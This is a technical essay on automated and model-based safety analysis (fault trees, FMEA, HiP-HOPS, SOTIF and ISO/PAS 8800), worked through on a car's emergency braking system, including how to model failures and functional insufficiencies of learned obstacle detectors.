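Even an accurate draft from a language model differs from a derived result. HiP-HOPS derives missed braking as an effect of power failure by combining the annotations of all six components. An engineer can check each step, and anyone who runs the tool on the same system model gets the same answer. A language model may reach the same conclusion by tracing both channels correctly or by producing a sentence that resembles entries in other FMEAs, and the finished row would look the same either way. If the designers add a second power supply and update the system model, HiP-HOPS will change the row, but a language model might repeat the old effect because it still sounds plausible.

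A language model, however, can suggest failures that nobody has annotated, such as a voltage dip that makes the radar report a false obstacle. It therefore seems sensible for language models to propose failure modes and annotations, for engineers to review them one component at a time, and for a conventional tool to work out the effects on the system.

A language model's suggestions are likely to be weakest for new technology. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) points out that FMEA becomes speculative when a system has no failure history. The model then has few comparable cases to draw on. Reviewers probably find it easier to correct a wrong entry than to notice a missing one, so engineers should list the failure modes of critical components themselves before reading the draft.

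## How complete and correct a generated analysis is

Missing entries are also hard to notice in a table that a tool has derived from annotations. Engineers may call such a table "complete", but the word can stand for three different claims:

- **Complete derivation:** the tool has found every consequence of the annotations and connections in the model.
- **Complete annotations:** the engineers have described every relevant way in which each component can fail.
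- **Faithful model:** the components and connections in the model match the system as built.

An algorithm can guarantee only that its derivation from the annotations is complete. The tool replaces a deviation with the equivalent upstream expression, multiplies out the brackets and deletes any combination that contains a smaller one. None of these steps changes the logic, so the minimal cut sets are equivalent to the annotations unless the program has a bug, stops early or discards some combinations on purpose.

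Engineers can test the software by running several tools on the same system. In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), component fault trees, HiP-HOPS and the program Fault-Tree+ produced the same minimal cut sets. The tools differ in how they approximate the effect of shared basic events on the probabilities. Agreement on the cut sets is good evidence that the algorithms work, but it can't reveal a mistake in the failure logic given to all three.

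### Deleting one connection from the braking model

Suppose an engineer forgets to draw the line from the power supply to the radar. In the real car, the camera and the radar still share the supply. If the tool treats the unconnected input as one that never fails, the fault tree for missed braking becomes:

K OR ((C OR D OR P) AND (R OR M))

This gives seven minimal cut sets: {K}, {C, R}, {C, M}, {D, R}, {D, M}, {P, R} and {P, M}. With a probability of 10⁻³ for each basic event, the two models compare as follows:

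| | Correct model | Line to the radar missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | 6 | 7 |
| Single-point failures | {K}, {P} | {K} |
| FMEA entry for a power failure | Causes missed braking | Causes missed braking only with R or M |
| Probability of missed braking | 2.004 × 10⁻³ | 1.006 × 10⁻³ |

The derivation is complete in both columns. The faulty model produces the longer list, but it hides the most important result and halves the calculated risk. If the model also omits the line to the camera, P does not appear in the analysis at all.

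A tool that warns about unconnected inputs would catch this mistake, unless the engineer had also deleted the power input from the radar's annotation, perhaps because an earlier radar had its own battery. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) recommends modelling a power supply shared by two processors as one component, but this works only if the engineer connects it to both.

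A missing annotation can be even harder to notice. If the engineer forgets D, the learned detector's failure to report an obstacle, the pairs {D, R} and {D, M} disappear from the analysis. The calculated probability falls only from 2.004 × 10⁻³ to 2.002 × 10⁻³, so nobody would suspect from the total that a failure mode is missing.

The list of possible faults can differ greatly between two models of the same system. In *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering*, Stewart, Liu and colleagues (2021) built an AADL equivalent of an aircraft wheel brake model that Bozzano and colleagues had analysed with xSAP. Both models have the same number of components and kinds of fault, but the xSAP model contains 261 possible faults and the AADL model 141. Part of the difference may come from how the faults were counted. Even so, each team's cut sets can be complete only for the faults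 it listed.

A model can also stop matching the system over time. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Integrating System Safety Models into SysML*, warn that safety analysts who work separately from the designers end up analysing old designs and misinterpreting them. Deriving the analysis from the current design model reduces both problems, although the finished product can still differ from that model. Their sample fault tree has a primary and a backup flight controller, with a note that it assumes no common cause or shared hardware. Omitting the power line builds a similar assumption into the braking model, which has no note stating it.

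The probabilities can be wrong even when the cut sets are right. Sherry and colleagues consider a flight controller that fails once in 1,000 hours of testing, which suggests a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. If that is the true rate, 63 per cent of such tests would record a different number of failures. They recommend replacing the single figure with a probability distribution, here a gamma with a shape of 1.5 and a rate parameter of 1,000. The middle 90 per cent of that distribution runs from about 0.0002 to 0.004 failures per hour, a factor of more than 20. Data like these do not justify a figure as precise as 2.004 × 10⁻³.

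### Experiments with analysts

Since people write the annotations, it matters whether a notation helps them get the failure logic right. In *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication*, Jung, Höfig and colleagues (2013) asked seven academic staff members working towards PhDs to use both component fault trees and ordinary fault trees, then repeated the experiment with eleven industry experts. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of correct or incorrect solutions, but participants rated component fault trees higher for consistency, clarity and maintainability. Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues report the same result for 18 participants, apparently the same people, and add that the tasks came from avionics.

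With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. It also compared two ways for people to build models, so it can't show whether a generated tree is better than a manual one. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) relies on worked examples to argue for component fault trees, on the grounds that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another.

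Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi, in *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Dynamic Fault Tree*, tested two notations that can express the order of failures. They randomly divided eight students and six researchers into two groups of seven, one for each notation. The participants modelled a system that helps elderly people live at home, in three tasks of increasing difficulty. They rated how completely they had captured the system, on a scale that ran from 0.2 to 1, and the experiment also scored the quality of their models. The group averages for the three tasks were:

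| | Dynamic fault trees | State-event fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own rating of completeness | 0.90, 0.86, 0.68 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.56 |
| Quality of the models | 6.7, 4.9, 3.2 | 7.4, 5.9, 3.9 |
| Minutes needed | 7.9, 9.1, 18.0 | 12.9, 21.1, 27.4 |

The group that used dynamic fault trees was more confident and produced slightly worse models. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the only significant result in the table is the difference in time for the second task. Dynamic fault trees resemble the ordinary fault trees that the students knew from lectures, which may explain some of the confidence. The experiment is too small to rank the notations, but it gives a reason not to treat an analyst's confidence as evidence of completeness.

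In a second experiment, described in *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree*, Mouaffo, Jamboti and Taibi had about 20 students each model a car's adaptive cruise control using both state-event fault trees and fault trees combined with Markov chains. The students again rated completeness themselves, and the averages of 0.73 and 0.70 did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that state-event fault trees were easier and more effective, but their data don't support this. The students rated these trees slightly lower for ease of use and took 22 minutes on average with them, compared with 16 for the other method.

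### Comparisons with manual analyses

A direct test of a generator would have one team annotate a model and run the tool while a second team analysed the same design by hand, then count the real failures each team missed. Few published studies take this form. The comparison of a SysML plug-in's output with a manual table measured length, not accuracy. Price's figures for AutoSteve measure working time, and the tests of language-model drafts mainly covered diagram reading and ratings. The wheel-brake study comes closer, but the one design flaw it exposed was not found through a generated fault tree, and a single flaw can't show how often either method misses something.

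Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, compared an engineer's predictions of fault effects with simulation results. They studied a Simulink model of an electric bicycle's motor and its software controller, whose engineers had not yet analysed its safety. Two of the researchers listed 15 faults, such as a broken speed sensor. The controller's designer, a co-author, rated them for plausibility, frequency and criticality, and the team dropped two as unrealistic. The researchers modelled the remaining 13 in a commercial fault simulator. The designer judged seven of these fault models accurate and six slightly inaccurate, and the team corrected those six.

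The designer then predicted the effect of each fault before seeing the simulation. Eight predictions matched and five did not, including these:

| Fault | Designer's prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor that reports the motor's position | Extremely high currents, then the motor stops | The program stops with an error message |
| Amplified controller output | Unnecessary acceleration | Marked oscillations in the controller output |
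| Constant controller output | Acceleration until the system reaches equilibrium or the fault disappears | Alternating very high and very low speeds |

A mismatch does not mean that the simulation was right. In the first case, the noise produced a position value of 0, outside the permitted range of 1 to 6, and the model of the power electronics couldn't handle it. The simulation exposed a bug in the model but did not show what a real bicycle would do. In the third case, the bicycle reached about 40 km/h, well above the legal limit of 25 km/h, but the fault switched on and off during the simulation, so the alternating speeds may reflect how the researchers triggered the fault.

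The study is good evidence that even a system's designer can mispredict the effects of single faults. It covers 13 hand-picked faults, one model and one expert, with no tests on a physical bicycle, so it does not give a general error rate. It also tested fault simulation, not a tool that combines annotations. The researchers estimate that learning enough about the system to design the faults took six months, so faster computation would have saved little of the total effort.

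### How engineers check a model

Reviewing every line of a large safety model is rarely practical. De Bossoreille, Delavault and colleagues (2023), in *MBSA Modelling guide and validation report*, point out that every reviewer would have to master both the language and the tool. In their guide to AltaRica models, written for a French project whose members included Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Thales, engineers list the units, failure modes, inputs and outputs in a specification before building the model. They then check the specification, each unit by itself, the structure of the whole model and finally its behaviour.

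These checks catch different mistakes in the braking system. For each unit, the guide recommends a truth table, which lists the output for every combination of inputs and internal states. The table for a working brake controller has four rows, one for each combination of present and missing reports. A reviewer who knows the design can see from the table, without reading any AltaRica, that the car should still brake if one report is missing. Comparing the model's structure with the wiring diagram can reveal the missing power line, which the truth table can't show.

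Running the model can also reveal gaps in the description of a system. In one of the guide's examples, a selector switches from a failed primary source to a backup when a monitor detects a lost output. The backup restores the output, so the monitor no longer detects a loss and the selector returns to the failed source. The simulator repeated this cycle until it reached its limit of 100 instantaneous transitions. De Bossoreille and colleagues removed the switch back from the model because the primary source could not recover. They advise engineers to ask the system's designer whether the real system can switch back, in case the description is incomplete.

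Engineers can also use simulation to check annotations, as in *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021). For the braking system, an engineer could cut the power in a detailed simulation and compare the result with the fault tree. This would reveal the missing line only if the simulation had a separate and correct description of the wiring.

An FMEA from HiP-HOPS can't serve as a second analysis to confirm the fault trees, because the tool derives the FMEA from them. A better check is for another engineer to use the design documents to work out how a few critical functions could fail, without seeing the annotations.

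### The aviation guideline ARP4761A

In civil aviation, the analysis also has to satisfy a regulator. ARP4761A, which the standards body SAE International issued in December 2023, describes how to assess the safety of aircraft and their systems. Manufacturers can use it to address European and US certification requirements, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). They first identify failure conditions and classify their severity, then assess the proposed architecture and derive safety requirements, and finally assess the completed design. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* lists model-based safety analysis among the methods the new edition formally introduces.

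Stewart and colleagues reviewed a draft of the appendix on this method before publication, so the final wording may differ. In the draft, the analysis was meant to be equivalent to traditional methods such as fault trees. The model had to capture the architecture and both normal and faulty behaviour, and to evolve with the design. Engineers would compare the resulting cut sets or failure sequences with the safety objectives, as they do with manual results.

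The draft described a safety model separate from the design model, though engineers could initially derive it from the design model. Equivalence to a manual fault tree is a modest standard because manual analysis, according to Stewart and colleagues, typically stops at the system level and leaves the details of software functions largely unexplored.

### Whether automation costs engineers their understanding

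One objection to automation is that engineers learn how a system fails by analysing it themselves. An engineer who draws the braking system's fault tree by hand has to ask where the camera and the radar get their power, while one who receives a finished list of cut sets might never ask, and so be less likely to notice that {P} is missing. The usual reply is that automation frees engineers from clerical work, leaving them more time to review the results.

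The reply assumes that companies spend the saved time on review instead of shortening the schedule, and that people learn as much from reading a result as from deriving it. The experiments above tested neither assumption.

The e-bike study suggests that engineers still learn something about a system when its analysis is generated, because they still have to describe the failures. While discussing the fault models, the designer thought of further faults that had never come up during the design, including battery degradation and faults in the power electronics, so the original list of faults was incomplete. Engineers who write annotations do similar work for each component, but they lose practice in tracing failures from one component to the next, which is how an analyst working by hand would discover the shared power supply.

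Companies could preserve some of that practice by borrowing a step from the e-bike study. Before running the tool, engineers would write down which single failures they expect to cause each top event. Afterwards, they would explain every difference between their list and the tool's results. An engineer who expected a power failure to prevent braking would then look for the missing line.

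## What counts as a failure mode of a learned component

The braking model treats the learned obstacle detector like any other part. Its expression for missed braking, Omission-cameraReport = D OR Omission-images, has the same form as the camera's, and HiP-HOPS would process both in the same way. The argument that this form suits a neural network needs four premises:

1. The component's output errors fall into a finite list.
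2. Every error comes from a bad input or from a fault inside the component.
3. The annotation stays valid when engineers install the component in another system.
4. A given deviation at the input always produces the same deviation at the output.

Boolean annotations depend on a finite list of errors with known causes and fixed effects. The annotations need to be valid in other systems only if they are reused, and the HiP-HOPS developers already rule out reuse for most programmable components.

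### A finite list of output errors

An object detector normally produces output in a fixed format. For each object it gives a box in the image, a class such as "pedestrian" and often a confidence value between 0 and 1. The format limits the ways in which the output can be wrong. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a road-sign detector that can miss a sign, report one that does not exist, put one in the wrong place or give it the wrong class. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, also considers unreliable confidence values. For the emergency brake, the five errors would look like this:

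| Error | Class of deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Omission | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| False object | Commission | The car brakes for a shadow |
| Wrong class | Value | The detector takes a pedestrian for a plastic bag, or the reverse |
| Wrong position | Value | The detector places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road, or the reverse |
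| Wrong confidence | Value | A real obstacle falls below the threshold for a report, or a false one rises above it |

The detector in the braking model reports to the controller only whether there is an obstacle. All five errors therefore reach the controller as a missing report or a false one. The only other way a yes-or-no output can be wrong is by being late, so the premise holds for this interface.

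However, it holds only once engineers have defined the correct output. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague as a requirement. Engineers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the detector must report one, how much of the person may be hidden and how many errors in a row are tolerable. They also need a threshold for position errors. Hawkins' sample requirement allows the reported position of a stop sign to be off by up to 1.2 metres, so only a larger error counts as a failure.

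Wrong confidence doesn't fit well in the list of failure modes. By Burton's definition, about 80 per cent of the objects a detector reports with a confidence of 0.8 should be real. A single value of 0.8 can't be wrong by that definition, whether or not the object exists. The error appears only over many detections, and a fault tree has no event for it. Burton's table lists unreliable confidence values as a weakness that leads to wrong classifications, which seems a better way to treat them.

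Free text is a much harder case. Suppose the designers replaced the detector with a model that describes the road in sentences, and the controller had to act on the description. An analyst could still write a finite list of failure modes, in which the description leaves out a cyclist, invents one or gets something about one wrong. But the last entry would cover "a cyclist is waiting" when the cyclist is about to cross, a confusion of left and right, and a sentence with two possible readings. These errors affect the braking differently, while the next component's annotation has only one variable for the whole class. It is hard to see what list of classes would solve this for free text in general. Engineers can avoid the problem by making the model choose between fixed answers such as "brake" and "do not brake", so that the finite list comes from the interface rather than the model.

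### Errors with nothing broken

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses the road at dusk, and the network reports no obstacle. The camera image is as good as that type of camera can produce in that light, and the processor runs the trained network correctly. In the braking model, this miss would count as D, an internal failure mode like a stuck valve, even though the input is normal and no part has failed.

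The flaw in the network differs from a basic event, which normally happens at some point and has a rate. The network has had the flaw since training, while the scene in front of the car changes from moment to moment. The classification can still be defended as a matter of terminology by calling the flaw a fault, much as Avižienis and colleagues call a programming mistake a dormant fault.

The car industry has separate standards for the two situations. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes SOTIF as the safety of the nominal function even if every element works as intended.

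The standard's central concept is the functional insufficiency. According to Simkin (2021), the standard distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. A detector has an insufficiency of specification if its specification covers only people who stand or walk, because it can meet that specification and still ignore someone lying on the road. It has an insufficiency of performance if the specification includes pedestrians at dusk but the network recognizes them poorly.

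Neither does any harm until a triggering condition activates it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes triggering conditions as specific conditions of the driving scenario, which in this case would be the low light together with the dark coat. In logical form:

missed pedestrian = insufficiency AND triggering condition

The network has the insufficiency on every trip until someone retrains it, so the first term is always true. If the engineers have described the condition precisely enough that it always leads to a miss, the probability of the miss equals the probability of the condition. Giving the insufficiency a probability of 10⁻³, as if it were a part that occasionally breaks, would make the result a thousand times too small.

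The triggering condition has no obvious place in an annotation because it comes from the scene, for which the braking model has no port. The same weather may also disturb the radar. A fault tree can include a triggering condition only if it is known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, but the standard aims to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones.

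These concepts apply beyond machine learning. Conrad and Schildbach used them on a trajectory planner that relies on numerical optimization instead of training. They assumed accurate maps and left out actuator failures to focus the analysis on the planner's own limits.

Burton adapts the fault-error-failure chain of Avižienis and colleagues to learned components. For the pedestrian at dusk, the chain has five steps:

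1. The training data contain too few pictures taken at dusk. This is the cause.
2. The trained network does not generalize to dark clothing in low light. This is the insufficiency.
3. A pedestrian in a dark coat appears at dusk, and the network's output is wrong.
4. A later processing step, such as a plausibility check, does not correct the error.
5. The detector as a whole fails, and the car may act unsafely.

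From this chain Burton derives an analysis similar to an FMEA. Some of its rows for a pedestrian detector are:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalization | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Network is sensitive to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately misleading images | Certificates that small changes cannot alter the output |
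| False pedestrian | Lack of generalization | Operating conditions differ from the training data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated network outputs | Recalibration of the confidence values | None |

The braking system already has the measure in the first row, because its radar channel provides other sensor data. The table has no column for a failure rate. Burton instead pairs measures with metrics, such as how much of the operating domain the training set covers.

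The assumption that every error comes from a bad input or an internal fault is therefore false, but engineers can correct it by adding insufficiencies as a third kind of cause.

### Faults in the network's processor

Some of what the braking model includes under D is ordinary failure, such as when the computer that runs the network overheats, crashes or loses part of its memory. These faults happen at a particular time and leave something broken, and engineers can estimate their rates from experience with similar chips.

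ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs. According to Hawkins, it refers engineers to ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults, which would include a programming mistake that swaps the colours in an image. Burton likewise leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the network to the established standards.

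A crash fits the classical scheme because the reports stop. A single flipped bit among the network's millions of stored numbers fits less well, because its effect depends on the scene. It may change nothing, or change the output for only a few images. The bit flip itself is still a normal basic event with a rate, and an analyst can still assume the worst effect, as the HiP-HOPS developers did for the valve.

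Separating the two kinds of cause is useful even in a simple model, because they call for different remedies. A second processor protects the car if the first one crashes, but if both run the same network on the same images, the second will miss any pedestrian the first one misses.

### New roads and new training data

Unlike conventional software, which needs a new annotation when its function changes, a learned component can need one even when its function and code stay the same. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, point out that fog and heavy rain matter greatly to a driverless regional train but generally not to automated vehicles inside a factory. An annotation written for a detector in the factory would probably omit fog, which could be the most important gap in the analysis if the detector were used on the train.

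Reuse is possible within stated limits. Conrad and Schildbach designed their planner for several driving functions and car models, and listed the conditions they assumed. The car drives on German divided motorways without pedestrians or cyclists, at temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and in winds below force 8. Burton writes this kind of limit as a contract, which has to hold for every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

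A stands for the assumptions about the operating domain and the surrounding system, M(i) is the output for input i, and G is what the component guarantees about that output. Burton adds that nobody can prove the guarantee holds for every input of a realistic system, so engineers have to infer it from evidence. The expressions in the braking table have no term for A, so an engineer who takes the detector's row from a library gets the logic without the conditions under which it was checked.

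Retraining can make an annotation out of date even in the same car. A network retrained on more pictures of dusk may recognize the dark coat but lose some ability the old version had. HiP-HOPS already lets engineers attach annotations to a particular implementation, so they could treat each trained version as a new implementation. This would stop them from applying an old annotation by accident, though they would still have to find out how the new version errs. The ISO document has a section on retraining, revalidation and renewed approval.

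The surroundings can also change while the network stays the same. Zeller and Schnitzer count this "drift" among the safety concerns for their train. They exclude changes in the obstacles themselves, reasoning that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime.

The expression D OR Omission-images would probably apply to any other car, but only because D is vague enough to cover every unexplained miss. Once engineers replace D with specific insufficiencies and triggering conditions, the annotation becomes informative but can no longer be reused for other cars.

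### One bad image, several possible outputs

A trained network is usually a fixed function, so the same image always gives the same output. But annotations refer to whole classes of images, such as missing or noisy ones, and the output can vary within a class. If the camera sends a black image, the network may report nothing, which is a miss if someone is on the road and correct if the road is clear. The network may also report an obstacle that does not exist, because nobody trained it on black images. A noisy image can lead to any of these results.

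A change too small for an engineer to call the image faulty may still make the detector's output wrong. Burton describes robustness as resilience to slight changes in the input, whether from sensor noise, weather or a deliberate attempt to fool the network. Patel and colleagues list inconsistent behaviour on similar inputs among the inherent limitations of machine learning. In such a case, the fault tree would have a deviation at the detector's output but none at its input.

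The cautious response is to assume that a missing image can cause either error. The detector's expression for unneeded braking would then become:

Commission-cameraReport = D′ OR Commission-images OR Omission-images

The broken camera (C) and the failed power supply (P) are now single-point failures for unneeded braking too. The number of cut sets rises from five to seven, and the probability of unneeded braking rises from 5 × 10⁻³ to 7 × 10⁻³, at 10⁻³ per event. This may be reasonable for black images but would be far too pessimistic for slight noise, because a usable detector handles most noisy images correctly.

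Engineers can be more precise by adding an event for the network's reaction. If N means that the image is noisy and S means that the noise makes the network miss the obstacle, the miss is N AND S. The HiP-HOPS study of a pre-collision system used a similar technique for errors that a protective mechanism fails to catch. A tool can process S like any other event, but S is not a fault, and its probability depends on the kind of noise and the scene.

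A design change can also make the effect predictable. In Hawkins' example, a processing step before the network may reject images that are too dark, too noisy or spoiled by dead pixels, and the vehicle can then enter a safe state. Every deviation that this check catches then has one defined effect, which the engineers chose. The picture of the pedestrian at dusk might well pass the check, because its image quality is good.

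### Component fault and deficiency trees

Marc Zeller of Siemens proposed a notation in 2022 that puts failures and functional insufficiencies into one tree. The component fault and deficiency tree extends the component fault tree, which gives each component a small tree of its own. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, sets the two definitions side by side:

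- Component fault tree: (IFM, OFM, B, G, SubCFT, C)
- Component fault and deficiency tree: (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

IFM and OFM are the input and output failure modes, B the basic events and G the gates. The next entry holds the trees of any subcomponents, and the last holds the connections. The additions are a set of deficiencies, D, and a set of mitigation measures, M, which are unrelated to the events D and M in the braking model. Zeller defines a deficiency as an insufficiency combined with its triggering conditions, so the network's weakness and the dark coat at dusk form a single event.

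A Siemens patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), explains how to draw the tree. Triangles represent input failure modes. A circle marked F is an internal failure, D a deficiency and M a measure. In the sample component, an OR gate joins an internal hardware failure and "deficiencies of ML algorithm". An AND gate then combines the result with a measure called "runtime robustness detection":

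(hardware failure OR deficiency) AND measure

The AND only makes sense if the last term means that the measure does not catch the error. Engineers can give the measure a diagnostic coverage, the share of errors it catches. At 90 per cent coverage, it would miss one error in ten.

The patent also describes a table that lists every deficiency with its measures, so that engineers can see which deficiencies have none. In one example, a network misclassifies a stop sign. The patent counts this as a deficiency of the algorithm, not a failure of the system, and suggests more training images or a second camera as remedies.

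To apply the notation to the emergency brake, suppose that the detector's computer also runs a simple motion check, which reports any large object moving into the car's path. Four events then replace the old D:

| Event | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| H | Failure | A hardware fault stops the detector's computer |
| W | Deficiency | The network does not recognize a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk |
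| L | Deficiency | The network does not report a person lying on the road |
| V | Measure | The motion check does not report the pedestrian either |

The expression for a missing report becomes:

Omission-cameraReport = Omission-images OR H OR L OR (W AND V)

The motion check does not help against L, because the person is not moving, or against H, because the check runs on the same computer. In the fault tree for missed braking, the sets {H, R}, {H, M}, {L, R}, {L, M}, {W, V, R} and {W, V, M} replace the pairs {D, R} and {D, M}. An engineer can see from these sets that nothing in the camera channel protects a person lying on the road. The motion check may also react to a drifting plastic bag, which would add a cause of unneeded braking.

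The program that solves the tree treats a deficiency as a basic event with a different letter. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021) had already written in *PANORover* that ordinary component fault trees can represent functional insufficiencies. The extension therefore doesn't let engineers express any new logic, but it prompts them to look for deficiencies and keeps these separate from failures, which have different remedies and come under different standards.

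### A toy car and a regional train

The published example is the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle that brakes for obstacles. In Zeller's account, a neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, ultrasonic sensors measure distances, and a fusion component combines the two. The hazards are a collision and an unintended stop, the same as for the emergency brake. The engineers described the hardware in Capella and added a fault tree for each component, working back from the actuators to the sensors.

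Zeller concludes that the method is feasible and that it shows where protection is missing. In his presentation, he does not compare the trees with another analysis or count what they omit. The example therefore shows that engineers can build such a model, but not how complete the model is.

Zeller also lists open problems. It is sometimes better to model an insufficiency and its triggering condition as separate elements than to combine them in one event. In the braking system, for instance, dusk might trigger several weaknesses at once. Different driving scenarios may bring different hazards and deficiencies, which makes the model more complex. In 2023 there was also no method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies. Known algorithms can calculate with such probabilities, as the patent describes, but that leaves open where the numbers would come from. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks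 as a possible approach.

The next planned application was safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train that ran from 2022 to 2024. Zeller announced that the project would use the trees to assess obstacle detection by machine learning. But neither Zeller and Schnitzer's paper on the results nor Zeller's keynote on the project, *safe.trAIn* (2025), mentions them. The partners may have used the trees internally, but the published safety argument does not rely on them.

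It relies on a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). The project listed 22 concerns, including inaccurate data labels, lack of robustness and unreliability in corner cases. Engineers break each concern down into goals for the particular train, set checkable requirements and collect evidence that the system meets them.

Such a list serves a different purpose from a fault tree. Inaccurate labels belong at the start of Burton's causal chain. They are not an event during a journey, so they can't be connected to a gate. The list also can't show what happens to the train when one detector misses a person. The project addressed that question with an architecture that combines the outputs of several detectors, some without AI, and a fault tree would suit this architecture well.

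Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not demonstrate protection against four of the concerns: synthetic training data, corner cases, uncertainty and data drift. To protect against corner cases, engineers would first need methods to find them and then a reliable way to recognize scenes unlike the training data.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to be used with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Jama Software (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors "caused by faults and functional insufficiencies".

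Hawkins quotes the main requirement for safety analysis, which is that engineers must analyse the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements, to determine whether the system can meet its safety requirements. The qualification matters for neural networks, which Zeller describes as hard to break down into functional blocks that people can understand. Engineers can analyse the image check, the network and the motion check as separate elements, but they may have nothing to annotate inside the network.

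They must also report the system's known insufficiencies, and where in the input space these occur, to the team responsible for the surrounding system. For the emergency brake, they might report that the detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, which is almost exactly the information needed to specify the deficiency W.

ISO's document has a section on safety analysis based on test results. Engineers can use guide words to work out most failure modes of a pump or valve before anyone has built it, but they may learn that a trained network has trouble at dusk only when they see that its misses in a test happened then. The list of deficiencies therefore depends on which scenes the testers included, and if none shows a person lying on the road, the testers will never find L.

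## Error rates, error sequences and operating conditions

Engineers can also learn from the same tests how often the detector misses pedestrians at dusk and how long each miss lasts. The event W cannot represent either, because it is only true or false. One missed image and five seconds of missed images therefore look the same in the fault tree, although only the second is likely to cause a crash.

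### From missed images to a collision

If a car's obstacle detector misses an obstacle in one image and finds it again in the next, the car briefly releases the brakes, then brakes slightly harder to compensate. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima therefore describe errors as sequences. STEAM is their model of how errors lead to harm. Its central concept is the hazardous error pattern, which specifies how long errors must last or how large they must be to cause hazardous behaviour. MoSAFE is their method for finding these patterns.

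In their example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and to stop five metres short. This takes 112.5 metres and 15 seconds, or 150 time steps of a tenth of a second. At every moment, the planning software calculates the deceleration it still needs from the speed v and the distance d:

v² / (2(d − 5))

While the brakes are off, d shrinks and v does not fall, so the required deceleration rises. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s². The analysis then works backwards from the car's behaviour to the detector:

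1. **The car.** The shortest interruption in braking that can cause a collision lasts 1.97 seconds. Several short interruptions are never worse than a single one of the same total length at the worst moment, so only the total matters for a safe limit. If the car fails to brake in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps, these lapses cannot cause a collision.
2. **The planner.** It releases the brakes whenever its input shows no obstacle. The dangerous pattern at its input is therefore the same, 19 or more steps without an obstacle.
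3. **The tracker.** This software follows objects from frame to frame and keeps an object in memory for a few frames after the detector loses it. It can bridge misses but never adds any, so a collision requires at least 19 missed frames at the detector.
4. **The detector.** The derivation stops here, because nobody can work out which images make a neural network miss an obstacle. Engineers have to estimate the probability of the pattern by testing.

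The third step is deliberately pessimistic. Many sequences with 19 misses are harmless, but the dangerous ones would be hard to describe exactly.

The result is a fault tree whose nodes are patterns instead of single events. In the braking model, D would become "the detector misses the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 frames". The gates would stay the same, and HiP-HOPS could process the new event like the old one.

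Patterns can also describe the size of an error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that if the car always brakes 14 per cent less than required, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner keeps correcting. If it brakes 50 per cent less, the overshoot is still under two metres, well within the five-metre margin. An annotation that listed "braking too weak" as a cause of collisions, without giving the size of the error, would greatly overstate the risk here.

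### Why the tracker matters

Suppose the tracker in this example can bridge nine missed frames in a row. If a detector misses every second frame, 75 in all, the tracker never loses an obstacle it has found. A second detector has a lower error rate but is more dangerous, because the 30 frames it misses are consecutive. The tracker bridges the first nine and then reports no obstacle for 21 steps, which is long enough for a collision.

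The same error rate can also correspond to very different risks. A detector might miss pedestrians in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in ten given consecutive frames is 10⁻¹⁰. If it instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame where that pedestrian appears, perhaps because of dark clothing, the error rate per frame is still 10 per cent, but the camera channel never reports the pedestrian in one approach out of ten.

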